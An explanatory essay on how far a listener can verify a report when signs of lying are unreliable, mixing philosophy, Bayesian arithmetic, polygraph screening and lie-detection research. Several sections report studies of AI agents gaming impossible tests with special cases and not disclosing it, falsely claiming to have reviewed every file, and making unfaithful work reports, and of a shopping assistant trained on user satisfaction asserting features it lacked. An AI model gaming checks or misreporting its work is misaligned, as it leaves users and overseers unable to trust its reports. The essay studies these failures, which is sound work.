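# How far a listener can verify a report when signs of lying are unreliable

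## What it means to check a report

A report is a statement in which a speaker tells a listener about something the speaker is better placed to know. Much of what people believe about the past, distant places or other people's work comes from reports. The listener cannot look at the fact itself and has to decide whether to believe someone who can. Checking a report means finding a reason to believe or doubt it other than the speaker's statement.

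A man selling a used car tells a buyer that it has never crashed. A programmer asks an AI system for a program that passes a set of tests, and the system replies that the program passes and that it did not alter the tests. The buyer did not own the car last year, and the programmer was doing something else while the system worked. Either of them may end up with a false belief, whether or not anyone lied to them.

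The AI system in this example is a *language model*, a program trained on a very large body of writing that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its *weights* are a huge collection of numbers that store what it learned in training and normally stay fixed while people use the model. When the model receives text, it uses its weights to turn the text into further numbers, called *activations*, which researchers with access to the model can read as it computes. *Fine-tuning* is additional training that changes the weights so that the model behaves differently. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. An *agent* is a model that can also open files and run commands. A *self-report* is a statement by an AI system about its own states, goals, knowledge or conduct, such as "I did not alter the tests."

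### Four ways a report can fail

Suppose the seller remembers the car hitting a wall in March. His statement is then a lie, which here means a statement that the speaker believes to be false. This is close to the philosopher Joseph Ellin's definition, as given in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says the most widely accepted definition also requires the speaker to intend the listener to believe the statement. The shorter definition is enough for a listener who wants to know whether the speaker believes his own words, and it avoids having to prove an intention, which is awkward when the speaker is a machine.

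Neither version requires a lie to be false. The encyclopedia retells a story by Sartre in which a prisoner is pressed to say where his comrade Gris is hiding. He says Gris is in the cemetery, though he thinks Gris is with his cousins. Gris happens to be in the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there, so the prisoner's lie was true.

Whether a language model believes anything is harder to say than whether a car salesman does. *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses working criteria. One is that a model believes a statement if it did well on training text that it could not have predicted well without taking the statement as true. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) considers a model fine-tuned to claim that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that it isn't. The training may instead have changed its belief, or left it with a conditioned reflex and no belief behind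 the words.

Now suppose the seller bought the car from a dealer who hid the crash from him. The seller says the car has never crashed, and he believes it. This is an honest error, a false statement that the speaker believes to be true. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, describe what looks like the same thing in software. After a user complained of missing database tables, an agent added code to create them and said that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the new routine discarded any chunk of instructions that began with a comment, and every chunk did. The agent found this out only after the user challenged it.

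People who work on AI often call any false output "hallucination". *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) objects to conflating hallucination with lying, and uses "lying" only when the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one.

A seller may also say "never crashed" because it sells cars, without knowing or caring whether it is true. This indifference to the truth is usually called bullshit, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1988). *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars* (Stokke and Fallis, 2025) explores a test for it, which is whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reasons, whatever he believed. Some liars also meet this test. In the paper's example, a patriotic orator tells the story of George Washington and the cherry tree while firmly believing it is false. She is lying, but she would have told the story whatever she believed,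 to look like a patriot. The seller who has no belief either way is not lying under the definition above, though this is disputed. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, allows that a statement may be insincere enough to be a lie if the speaker merely does not believe it is true, without believing it is false.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measure a model's indifference to the truth. They take the probability *p* that the model assigns to a statement being true and the claim *y* that it makes (1 for "true", 0 for "false"), and compute the correlation *r* between the two over many statements. Their index is 1 − |*r*|. A sincere speaker has *r* near +1, even if many of its beliefs are mistaken, and a systematic liar has *r* near −1. Both score close to 0 on the index, because what they say still depends on what they believe. A score near 1 means that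 the model's claims have little correlation with its beliefs.

In one experiment by Liang and colleagues, a shopping assistant received information that a product had a feature the customer wanted, information that it lacked the feature, or no information about it. Before training that rewarded user satisfaction, the small model Llama-3-8b claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases where it had no information and 11.8% of cases where it had information that the feature was absent. After the training, these rates rose to 84.5% and 67.9%. The model is old and the rates are no guide to current systems, but the researchers' explanation is still useful. They attribute the change mainly to the model's claims matching its beliefs less closely, rather than to the model becoming confused about the products.

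The last failure involves no false statement. The seller might say, truthfully, that he has driven the car for two years without a scratch, and leave out the crash the year before that. Researchers call this *paltering*, the use of true statements to create a false impression. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2014) describes a used-car experiment in which the car had twice failed to start within the year and the buyer asked whether it had ever had problems. The seller could lie by saying "This car has never had problems," or palter by saying, truthfully, that it drove smoothly and had started without trouble the week before, in severe cold.

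The AI system's report can fail in this way too. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave coding agents tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so any pass had to be a cheat. Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 such tasks, each time by writing a special case into its program to fit the faulty test. It never left an edited test file behind. An agent that had done this and then wrote "I did not alter the tests" would be telling the truth, but the programmer would believe that the program worked.

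Ghosh's agents did not go that far. The three models cheated 55 times, and each time the agent named the special case when Ghosh asked for a final report. Without that request, Sonnet and the larger model Opus mentioned it in none of their 52 cheats, mostly because they wrote nothing to the user. Silence is not a lie on the traditional definition, which requires a statement, although some philosophers count deliberate withholding as lying.

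A car buyer with a perfect lie detector could still buy a car that has crashed. The detector would flag every statement the speaker believes to be false and nothing else. It would catch a seller who remembers the car hitting a wall and denies it, but not one whom the dealer fooled, one who never looked into the car's history, or one who misled the buyer with carefully chosen true statements.

### Cues, hits and false alarms

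No such machine exists, and real detectors work from cues. A cue is anything observable that is more common with lies than with honest statements, or the reverse. If liars hesitate more often than honest speakers do, then hesitation is a cue, even though many honest people hesitate and many liars don't. A listener who flags every hesitant speaker will therefore make mistakes of two sorts. Here is an invented set of 100 reports, in which "honest" means only that the statement is not a lie:

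| | Flagged | Not flagged | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lies | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest statements | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| All reports | 28 | 72 | 100 |

The *hit rate* is the share of lies that the detector flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of honest statements that it flags, here 16 of 80, or 20%. The chance that a flagged report is a lie depends on both rates and on how common lies are, and can be calculated with Bayes' rule.

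Even a perfect lie detector would pass some misleading reports. Suppose that, of the same 100 reports, the 80 that are not lies include six honest errors, five false claims by speakers who neither knew nor cared whether they were true, and five palters. The detector would flag the 20 lies and pass the other 80, but 16 of those, one in five, would still leave the listener with a false belief.

Published detection rates may also measure how well a method detects something other than lying. Ghosh applied fixed rules to a log of the agents' actions. The rules flagged 27 of the 55 cheating runs and 5 of 202 honest runs, which gives a hit rate of 49% and a false-alarm rate of about 2.5% for detecting cheating. A language model that read only the agents' final reports caught all 55, but those reports admitted the cheating. The sample contained no agent that cheated and denied it, so the model's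 score is no evidence that it could spot one.

The opposite mistake occurred in Ghosh's pilot, which used a much smaller model. A label based only on the model's actions marked nine runs as false claims to have finished the job, but all nine reports disclosed that the model had changed the test.

### Three grounds for belief

A listener can judge a report partly by how the speaker behaves. Behaviour can expose a lie to the extent that lying changes it, but it is of little use for detecting an honest error, because the mistaken speaker is sincere. Palterers, who mislead by saying true things, may be nearly as hard to detect. Rogers and colleagues argue that anxiety and guilt give some liars away, while a palterer can still think of himself as honest and so looks honest. Their experiments did not measure this directly, but it fits a survey of 65 executives on a negotiation course, in which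 80% said they regarded their own paltering as honest.

The listener can also consider the speaker's incentives, even before the speaker says anything. A car seller gains if the buyer believes the car has a clean history, so the buyer has reason to discount that claim, whether he suspects a lie, a palter or indifference to the truth. An admission that the car did crash deserves more belief, since it costs the seller money. *Bayesian Bullshit* (Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra, 2024) models a speaker who knows nothing and only wants the listener to choose a high number. Such a speaker always sends the "high" message, so a "low" message can come only from someone who knows the facts, and the listener can interpret it without allowing for the chance that the speaker is ignorant.

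Incentives do not settle what a particular speaker will do. Rogers and colleagues told their online participants that the truth gave them a 30% chance of selling the car and earning a dollar, and that misleading the buyer gave them 60%. Of those choosing between the truth and a lie, 56% lied, while 73% of those choosing between the truth and a palter (a true but misleading statement) paltered for the same money. In a second run, they raised the chance of a sale after a lie to 90% and left the palter at 60%. Paltering was still more common, at 61% against 48% for lying. A buyer who reasoned from the payoffs alone would have expected more lying than paltering. Incentives also do not help a listener detect an honest error, which a speaker can make even with every reason to be accurate.

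When signs of lying are unreliable, a listener can still check a report against evidence that does not depend on the speaker's word, such as a repair invoice, an accident register, or a log that an AI agent cannot edit. Such evidence can expose a false statement whether or not the speaker meant to deceive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, and used the record of each run to see which files the agent had opened. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent had not opened every file. A separate language model then compared the agent's account with that record. In 52.8% of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27.5% it did not mention the gap, and in the remaining fifth or so it disclosed it.

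Smyth and colleagues draw no conclusion about intent, and their record would not support one. A false claim to have read everything could be a lie, a lost count or a stock closing phrase. The harm to the person relying on the review is much the same in each case. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file. The cause matters more when deciding what to do next, since better record-keeping might prevent a lost count but would do nothing about a willingness to lie.

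The available evidence can also be too thin to show whether a report is true. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports, but they counted claims that went beyond the records as well as claims that the records contradicted. An agent that declares a fix successful after too narrow a test has claimed more than it showed, but the fix may still work. When they sorted 395 claims that agents had already conceded were wrong or unsupported, they left 56 unclassified because the records did not establish the state of the work. Even when records exist, they help the listener only if someone competent and disinterested has examined them.

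Even a good check of the literal claim in a palter won't expose the deception, because the claim is true. A witness would confirm that the car started in the cold last week. Likewise, comparing the test file before and after the job would confirm the agent's claim that it left the tests alone. But the programmer wants to know whether the program works, and Ghosh's set-up checked that separately. After each run, the host ran a copy of the finished program against the task's original, correct tests, which the agent had never seen. Every program that had passed an impossible task failed them.

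## What a listener can infer from an unreliable cue

In the invented set of 100 reports above, the detector flagged 28, and 12 of those were lies. A listener who sees a flag and knows nothing else should put the chance of a lie at 12 in 28, or 43%, up from 20% before the flag. Bayes' rule gives the same answer without a full table of cases.

The rule is easiest to use with odds. If 20 of 100 reports are lies, the odds of a lie are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Write L for "the speaker is lying", H for "the speaker is honest" and C for whatever the listener observes. P(C | L) is the probability of the observation when the speaker is lying. The basic rules of probability give two equations:

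P(L | C) = P(C | L) × P(L) / P(C)

P(H | C) = P(C | H) × P(H) / P(C)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(C):

P(L | C) / P(H | C) = [P(L) / P(H)] × [P(C | L) / P(C | H)]

The left side is the odds of a lie after the observation. The first bracket is the *prior odds*, the odds before the observation. The second is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the observation if the speaker is lying divided by its probability if the speaker is honest. The invented detector flagged 60% of lies and 20% of honest statements, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 3. It raises the odds of a lie from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of 3/7, or 43%, as before.

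The absence of a flag is also evidence. That detector left 40% of lies and 80% of honest statements unflagged, so a missing flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 and lowers the chance of a lie from 20% to 11%. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 doesn't change the chance of a lie, however striking it is. If 90% of liars and 90% of honest people sweat under questioning, sweating doesn't make a speaker any more likely to be lying.

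Now take a better detector, with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 8, and silence has one of 20/90, or about 0.22. What the listener should conclude still depends heavily on how common lies were to begin with:

| Chance of a lie beforehand | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 47% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 67% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

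In the first row, 100 of the 10,000 reports are lies. The detector flags 80 of those lies, but it also flags 10% of the 9,900 honest reports, which is 990. As a result, only 80 of the 1,070 flagged reports are lies.

Catching more lies would barely help here. With a hit rate of 100% and the same false-alarm rate, a flag would raise the chance of a lie from 1% to 9%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% and leaving the hit rate at 80% would raise that chance to 45%. The likelihood ratio of a flag can never exceed 1 divided by the false-alarm rate, so when lies are rare, a flag is convincing only if the detector almost never flags honest people.

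A flag can be worth acting on without being convincing. Suppose a used-car buyer thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller is lying about a crash. A $100 inspection would reveal the crash, and buying a crashed car would cost him $5,000. Without a flag, his expected loss from skipping the inspection is $50, so he doesn't pay for one. If a flag raises the chance of a lie to about 7.5%, his expected loss rises to about $375, and he should pay for the inspection even though the seller is probably honest.

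The buyer might base his starting estimate of 1% on how often sellers in general lie about crashes, or on what this seller stands to gain. Another buyer might agree with him on the likelihood ratio but start from 20%, and so reach a very different conclusion from the same flag.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this reasoning to screening government employees. A polygraph records bodily responses such as heart rate, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. One theory is that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes these responses. Fear of being disbelieved can also cause them, so the polygraph is an unreliable cue.

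The council imagined 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. It assumed a test more accurate than it thought real polygraphs were, and worked out the results for three thresholds. A threshold is the score above which an examinee "fails". The chances in this table follow from the council's counts:

| Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy | Chance that someone who passes is a spy |
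|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 | 1 in 4,197 |
| 5 of 10 | 340 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 1,931 |
| 2 of 10 | 39 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 1,245 |

At the threshold that catches eight spies, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 5. At the threshold that catches only two, the ratio rises to about 51. Even then, a person who fails is still far more likely to be loyal than to be a spy. Moving the threshold only trades false alarms for missed spies, without changing the test itself.

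The same test gives much better results on criminal suspects. If 5,000 of 10,000 suspects are guilty and the threshold again catches 80% of them, 4,800 people fail and 4,000 of those, or 83%, are guilty. The National Research Council found that the base rate, the share of examinees who are deceptive, mattered far more than the quality of the test. If one employee in 1,000 is a spy and the threshold catches half the spies, the council calculated that a poor test gives 545 false alarms for each spy caught and a good test gives 70, about an eighth as many. If half the examinees are deceptive, both figures fall about a thousandfold, to 0.55 and 0.07.

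Passing the test means little at the strictest threshold, where it lowers the chance that an employee is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,245. Yet it seemed to the National Research Council that officials in several agencies believed passing "cleared" a person of suspicion. Repeating the test might not have helped much. A spy has an 80% chance of passing a test that catches 20% of spies. Even if his results on different occasions were independent, he would pass three times in a row about half the time.

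Screening of this kind can still narrow a search. At the loosest threshold, eight of the ten spies are among the 1,606 people who fail, and investigating them is less work than investigating all 10,000. The National Research Council recommended that if agencies used the polygraph for screening at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate in detail, never as grounds for a personnel decision. This approach works only if the investigation can distinguish spies from loyal employees better than the polygraph did.

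These figures assume that the hit rate and false-alarm rate are known, but measuring them requires knowing who was really lying. At the US Department of Energy, 85 of the first 2,000 employees screened showed a suspicious response, and officials told the National Research Council that all 85 were cleared after admitting minor security lapses. If the test was meant to find spies, these were 85 false alarms. Some people in the programme took the admissions as evidence that the test was highly accurate, but it was unproven even as a test for minor lapses, because nobody had similarly questioned a comparison group of people who passed. Almost everyone with a security clearance has reportedly committed some minor lapse, so those who passed might have confessed just as often if questioned.

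A later review, *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique* (2018), cites the council's conclusion that a common form of polygraph test does better than chance but has an unknown error rate. Defenders of the technique claim an accuracy of 90% or more. If the test correctly classifies 90% of liars and 90% of honest people, a failed test has a likelihood ratio of 9, which raises the probability that the speaker is lying from 1 in 1,000 to a little under 1 in 100. These rates can also change once speakers learn what the listener is looking for.

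### How few lies a detector may miss

Listeners often care more about whether they can rely on a report that showed no sign of lying than about catching liars. Suppose a listener starts with no idea whether the speaker is lying, so the odds are even, and wants to be 95% sure that such a report is honest. He needs odds of 19 to 1 in favour of honesty.

Write *m* for the miss rate, the share of lies that the detector fails to flag, and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Among unflagged reports, the odds of honesty are (1 − *f*) to *m*. The listener's condition is therefore

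(1 − *f*) / *m* ≥ 19, or *m* ≤ (1 − *f*) / 19.

If a report is as likely to be a lie as the truth, a listener who wants to be 95% sure it is true when the detector raises no alarm needs a detector that misses few lies. With a 10% false-alarm rate, it can miss at most 4.7% of them. A detector with an 80% hit rate misses 20%, more than four times that limit, so the listener can be only 82% sure. Eliminating false alarms would raise the limit only to 5.3%. For 99% confidence, a detector with a 10% false-alarm rate can miss only about one lie in 110.

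A more trusting listener can accept a worse detector. If he believes at the outset that one report in five is a lie, his prior odds of honesty are 4 to 1, and the permitted miss rate is four times as high, at 19%. The 80% detector just falls short. If he thinks only one report in 100 is a lie, he is already 99% sure that a report is honest and needs no detector to reach 95%. His confidence then comes almost entirely from his prior belief, so he should not credit the detector with it.

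### Balanced accuracy and AUROC

Studies of lie detection usually summarise a detector's performance in a single number. The simplest is the percentage of correct judgments, which can be badly misleading when lies are rare. In the National Research Council's example, the strictest threshold classifies 99.5% of employees correctly but misses eight out of ten spies. Declaring all employees loyal without testing them would be correct 99.9% of the time.

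*Balanced accuracy* avoids this problem by giving lies and honest statements equal weight. It is the average of the hit rate and the share of honest statements that the detector passes, so a detector that flags nothing scores (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. It does not depend on how common lies are. For that very reason it can't give the listener's final confidence, which does. It also conceals how the errors divide between misses and false alarms. These three invented detectors all have a balanced accuracy of 0.85:

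| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance that a flagged report is a lie, if 1% are lies | Chance that an unflagged report is honest, if half are lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1% | 42% | 77% |
| 80% | 10% | 7.5% | 82% |
| 99% | 29% | 3.3% | 99% |

Someone looking for a rare liar would want the first detector, but someone who needs to rely on unflagged reports would want the third, because only the third meets the 95% requirement when starting from even odds.

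Many detectors produce a score, and the user chooses the threshold. Lowering the threshold raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Plotting one rate against the other for every threshold gives a curve called the *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC, a name from radar and sonar engineering. The area under it, the AUROC, runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect detector. The National Research Council used this area as its "accuracy index" and assumed a value of 0.90 for the test in the spy example.

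The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen lie gets a higher score than a randomly chosen honest statement. The National Research Council explains that with an AUROC of 0.8, someone who sees many such pairs and always picks the higher score will find the liar eight times out of ten. But a car buyer has to interpret a single seller's score, rather than choose between two sellers knowing that exactly one is lying.

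The council marks two thresholds on a curve with an AUROC of 0.8. The "friendly" threshold flags 50% of deceptive people and 12% of honest ones, while the "suspicious" one flags 88% and 50%. Both have a balanced accuracy of 0.69. If a lie and an honest statement are equally likely beforehand, a flag makes a lie 81% likely at the friendly threshold but only 64% likely at the suspicious one. Without a flag, the chance that the speaker is honest is 64% at the friendly threshold and 81% at the suspicious one.

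Interpreters may apply even the same written threshold differently. The National Research Council describes a 1981 mock-crime study in which six experienced interpreters rated 30 polygraph charts on the same eight-point scale. If all six had used the same point on the scale as the cutoff for calling a chart deceptive, their false-alarm rates would have ranged from 27% to 76%. A listener who hears that an examinee "failed" would need to know which interpreter read the chart.

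### Why adding cues helps less than expected

A natural response to weak cues is to collect many of them. This works very well if the cues are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. Cues are independent if, among liars, showing one makes a speaker no more or less likely to show another, and the same holds among honest speakers.

Suspicion can rise sharply when two independent detectors agree. If each has an 80% hit rate and a 10% false-alarm rate, and both flag a report, the likelihood ratio is 8 × 8 = 64, which raises a 1% chance that the report is a lie to 39%. If neither flags it, a 50% chance that the report is honest rises to slightly over 95%, which meets the 95% requirement that either detector alone would fall far short of.

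Much weaker cues would also work if there were enough of them. Suppose that 60% of liars and 40% of honest speakers show each of several independent cues. The likelihood ratio for lying is 1.5 when a cue is present and 1/1.5 when it is absent, so one absent cue cancels one that is present. With ten cues, a typical liar shows six and lacks four, for a combined ratio of 1.5² = 2.25. With a hundred, he shows about 60 and lacks 40, and the combined ratio is 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000.

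People can barely detect lies from nonverbal cues such as facial expressions and gestures, according to the review *Lie Detection*. One possible reason is that many of the cues have the same cause. A nervous speaker may sweat, fidget and stumble over words all at the same time, so a listener who has noticed the sweating learns little more from the fidgeting. The National Research Council makes the general point that when tests are combined, any dependence between them reduces the new information each one adds.

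Suppose that 60% of liars are nervous and 30% of honest speakers are, and that every cue depends only on nervousness. A listener with a thousand cues could establish for certain that a speaker is nervous, but that would still be only weak evidence of lying, with a likelihood ratio of 60/30 = 2.

The same ceiling appears when nervousness is a matter of degree. Suppose nervousness follows one bell curve among honest speakers and another among liars, with the same standard deviation, which we use as the unit of measurement. Liars are more nervous by *d* on average. Each cue equals the speaker's nervousness plus a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors are unrelated to one another.

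If the listener averages *k* readings, the gap between the two groups' averages is still *d*. The variance of the averaged reading within each group is 1 + *s*²/*k*, where the 1 comes from real differences in nervousness between people and the rest from errors in reading it. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation gives the separation between the groups:

separation = *d* / √(1 + *s*²/*k*)

As *k* grows, the errors average out and *s*²/*k* shrinks towards zero, but the 1 remains, so the separation approaches *d* but never exceeds it. With equal numbers of liars and honest speakers, the best threshold is halfway between the two averages, and the share of correct judgments is the area under a standard bell curve to the left of half the separation.

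Here is the result for *d* = 0.5 and *s* = 1. The last column is for cues that are each as informative as a single reading of nervousness but are independent of one another, so that their separation grows with the square root of their number:

| Number of cues | Accuracy if all reflect nervousness | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 58% | 60% |
| 10 | 59% | 71% |
| 100 | 60% | 96% |

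Two independent cues do as well as any number of cues that depend on nervousness alone. The exact percentages depend on the assumption of bell curves. The National Research Council made the same assumption for its ROC calculations and warned readers not to take the resulting figures literally. Whatever the shape of the curves, no number of nervousness readings can reveal more about lying than the speaker's true level of nervousness would.

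Consulting more people about the same evidence has the same limit. The National Research Council points out that when several examiners score one polygraph chart independently, averaging their scores removes some of their individual mistakes. But even if the examiners agreed perfectly about the chart, they would still be uncertain whether the examinee was lying or afraid.

A listener can infer more from nervousness by finding out how nervous the speaker normally is and looking for a change. This removes some of the variation between people, so any effect of lying is easier to see. Polygraph examiners try something similar by comparing a person's responses to relevant questions with their responses to other questions. But an honest suspect may be nervous only about the crime, because he fears being disbelieved about it. The comparison would not correct for that fear, and the National Research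 Council cites evidence that truthful people under suspicion can show the responses expected of liars.

The listener can also look for evidence that has a different cause from the cue. Suppose that half of the sellers who lie about a crash have a repair invoice in the glovebox, and that 1% of honest sellers do too, perhaps because a dealer hid the crash from them. The invoice then has a likelihood ratio of 50. If a buyer initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the seller is lying, knowing for certain that the seller is nervous raises it only to 2%. Finding the invoice as well raises it to 50%, provided that nervousness is unrelated to having an invoice among both liars and honest sellers.

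## How well people detect lies

To measure how well people detect lies, psychologists ask some volunteers to lie or tell the truth and others to judge which they did. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, pooled 206 reports of such experiments, with 24,483 listeners in total. In a typical experiment, 41 listeners each judged 16 statements by 16 strangers, and each statement lasted 52 seconds. The listeners had no polygraph, no training and no chance to check anything. For about nine in ten groups of listeners, half the statements were lies, so guessing would have given 50% correct.

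On average, the listeners judged 54% of statements correctly. They were more inclined to believe than to disbelieve, so they did better with honest statements, judging 61.34% of them correctly. They identified 47.55% of lies (the hit rate) and mistook about 39% of honest statements for lies (the false-alarm rate).

Such a listener says "lie" after 47.55% of lies and 38.66% of honest statements, which gives a "lie" verdict a likelihood ratio of 1.23. The listener says "honest" after 61.34% of honest statements and 52.45% of lies, a ratio of 1.17 in favour of honesty. Someone who starts with even odds should therefore put the chance of a lie at 55% after hearing "lie", and the chance of honesty at 54% after hearing "honest". Bond and DePaulo also counted how often each verdict was right in 187 groups of listeners who heard equal numbers of lies and honest statements, and got 55.84% for "lie"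 and 54.12% for "honest". If one statement in five is a lie, a "lie" verdict raises the chance of a lie from 20% to 24%, and an "honest" verdict lowers it to 18%.

Accuracy varies little from one experiment to another. Of the 292 groups that sorted statements into lies and truths, more than three quarters scored above 50% and fewer than one in seven above 60%. The best group scored 73% and the worst 31%, but some extreme scores in small groups are due to chance. After allowing for this, Bond and DePaulo estimated that the groups' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.5 percentage points. The groups that caught more lies also tended to disbelieve more honest speakers, which suggests they were mostly more suspicious rather than better at telling lies from truths.

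People detect lies better when they only hear the speaker than when they only see him. Their accuracy averaged 50.5% with silent video, 53% with sound alone and 54% with both. In experiments that compared silent video with a written transcript, people did better with the transcript. American courts nonetheless tell jurors to consider a witness's demeanour on the stand.

### Wrong cues or weak cues

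People might detect lies badly because they look for the wrong cues, or because lying leaves few cues to find. The first explanation sounds plausible. Averted gaze was the most commonly mentioned sign of lying in 51 of 58 countries surveyed, but *Cues to deception* (2003) found no connection between eye contact and lying. In that paper, DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of 158 cues and found that many had little or no connection with lying. Liars did tend to be tenser and less forthcoming, and their stories were less convincing.

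Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, tested the two explanations with the *lens model*, a method the psychologist Egon Brunswik devised for studying judgments made from uncertain cues. Researchers record cues in each statement, such as hesitation and the number of details. They then work out one formula that predicts from these cues whether the speaker is lying, and another that predicts from the same cues whether listeners will think so. If the two formulas give similar predictions, listeners are using roughly the right cues.

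The model splits accuracy, measured as the correlation between lies and listeners' verdicts, into three parts:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lies) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how well the two predictions match)

0.21 = 0.36 × 0.63 × 0.93

The last number is close to its maximum of 1, so listeners mostly use the right cues. A perfect match would raise accuracy only from 0.21 to about 0.23. If listeners also applied the cues with perfect consistency, accuracy would reach 0.36, the limit set by how well the cues predict lying. In lens-model studies of other judgments, the cues' predictive accuracy averages 0.80. With cues that good, the same listeners would reach 0.47.

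The figure of 0.93 is less certain than the others. Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it in any single study, so they calculated it from averages over different sets of studies. The calculation also assumes that the parts the two formulas fail to predict are uncorrelated. If they are slightly correlated, as they tend to be in other fields, the figure falls to between 0.73 and 0.86. Even at 0.73, correcting the listeners' choice of cues would raise accuracy only to about 0.27.

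Across 57 cues, those more closely connected with lying tended to have more influence on listeners' verdicts, with a correlation of 0.59. For example, listeners distrust statements with few details, and liars do give fewer details. But listeners also distrust people who seem incompetent, and the three studies that examined this found almost no connection with lying. On average, cues were nearly three times as strongly related to verdicts as to actual lies.

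People also seem to be better at judging whether someone is lying than at explaining how they do it. Eye contact was only weakly related to their verdicts, although people often cite it in surveys as a cue to lying.

Published estimates may overstate how well cues distinguish lies from truth. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, the psychologist Timothy Luke used simulations to show how small studies and a preference for publishing positive results could greatly inflate these estimates. He concluded that the literature is not enough to establish whether any particular cue is real.

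In nine studies reported in *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere and colleagues (2023) found that people performed at chance when they could use any cues they liked, but could tell lies from truths when told to judge only by how detailed a statement was. This is compatible with the lens model, since relying on one fairly good cue should make verdicts more consistent, but it means the usual 54% accuracy is not a fixed limit.

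### Formulas, training and expertise

A formula can combine cues more consistently than a person. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, reviewed studies of 144 groups of speakers in which researchers had predicted lying from at least two cues. The average correlation between prediction and truth was 0.52, but this is too high because researchers fitted each formula to statements they already knew to be true or false. Hartwig and Bond estimated that the correlation would fall to 0.42 on new statements, which corresponds to about 68% correct.

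If such a formula does equally well on lies and honest statements, a flag has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, an improvement on 1.2. But a listener who starts with even odds and gets no flag can still be only 68% sure that the speaker is honest. The formulas used from 2 to 255 cues, and the number made no significant difference, as one would expect if many of the cues have a common cause, such as nervousness. On average, the best single cue in a study had a correlation of 0.43 with lying, compared with 0.52 for all the cues together.

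Few listeners could use a formula like this anyway, because someone first has to collect many lies and honest statements made in similar circumstances and find out which are which. A car buyer talking to one seller has no such collection.

Training improves lie detection slightly. *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch et al., 2016) combined 30 controlled studies and found an average gain of about a third of a standard deviation. Trained people caught more lies but were no better at recognising honest statements. Lessons on what speakers say worked better than lessons on how they behave, which fits the poor results from silent video.

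Experience does not seem to help people detect lies. Bond and DePaulo's data included 2,842 people whose jobs supposedly made them good at it, among them police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors. In 19 studies, experts and non-experts judged the same statements, and the experts did no better. Across the wider literature, experts were more suspicious, judging 52% of statements honest, compared with 56% for other people.

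Some people will score highly on a lie-detection test by luck, so one high score doesn't establish the exceptional gift that some researchers have claimed to find in rare individuals. If every listener has a 54% chance of judging each statement correctly, about 7% of them will get at least 12 out of 16 right. A typical group of 41 will then contain about three people who score 75% or more with no special talent. To show that high scorers are talented, a researcher would have to test them again on new statements. A later analysis by Bond and DePaulo, which Hartwig and Bond cite, found that people barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

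### Lies with more at stake

Most of these experiments involve students who lose little if nobody believes them. Critics argue that a murder suspect has much more to fear, and that fear or guilt will show in his face or voice. Hartwig and Bond call this the leakage hypothesis. If it is right, 54% could seriously underestimate how well a detective or a juror can detect lies.

The evidence is mixed on whether lies are easier to detect when speakers are motivated to succeed. *Cues to deception* reports that cues were more pronounced when speakers were motivated. In 20 studies that deliberately varied motivation, Bond and DePaulo found that motivated speakers' lies were slightly easier to detect, by about a sixth of a standard deviation. But when they compared all studies with motivated speakers to all those without, accuracy was almost the same, at 53.9% and 53.4%.

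Honest people with a lot to lose may also look dishonest. In the silent videos, viewers believed 54% of statements by unmotivated speakers but 47% of those by motivated speakers. If high stakes make liars and honest speakers equally nervous, a listener will grow more suspicious but no more accurate.

Hartwig and Bond also checked whether a formula could use cues that people might be missing. Their review included 16 groups of highly motivated speakers, most of them lying to cover up a crime, usually in a real criminal investigation. The correlation between predicted and actual lying was 0.55 for these speakers and 0.54 for speakers with no special motivation. Sixteen groups are too few to rule out a modest difference, and researchers can study lies in criminal cases only if somebody later established the truth, so the lies studied may not be typical. Still, these results don't suggest that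 high stakes make lies easy to spot.

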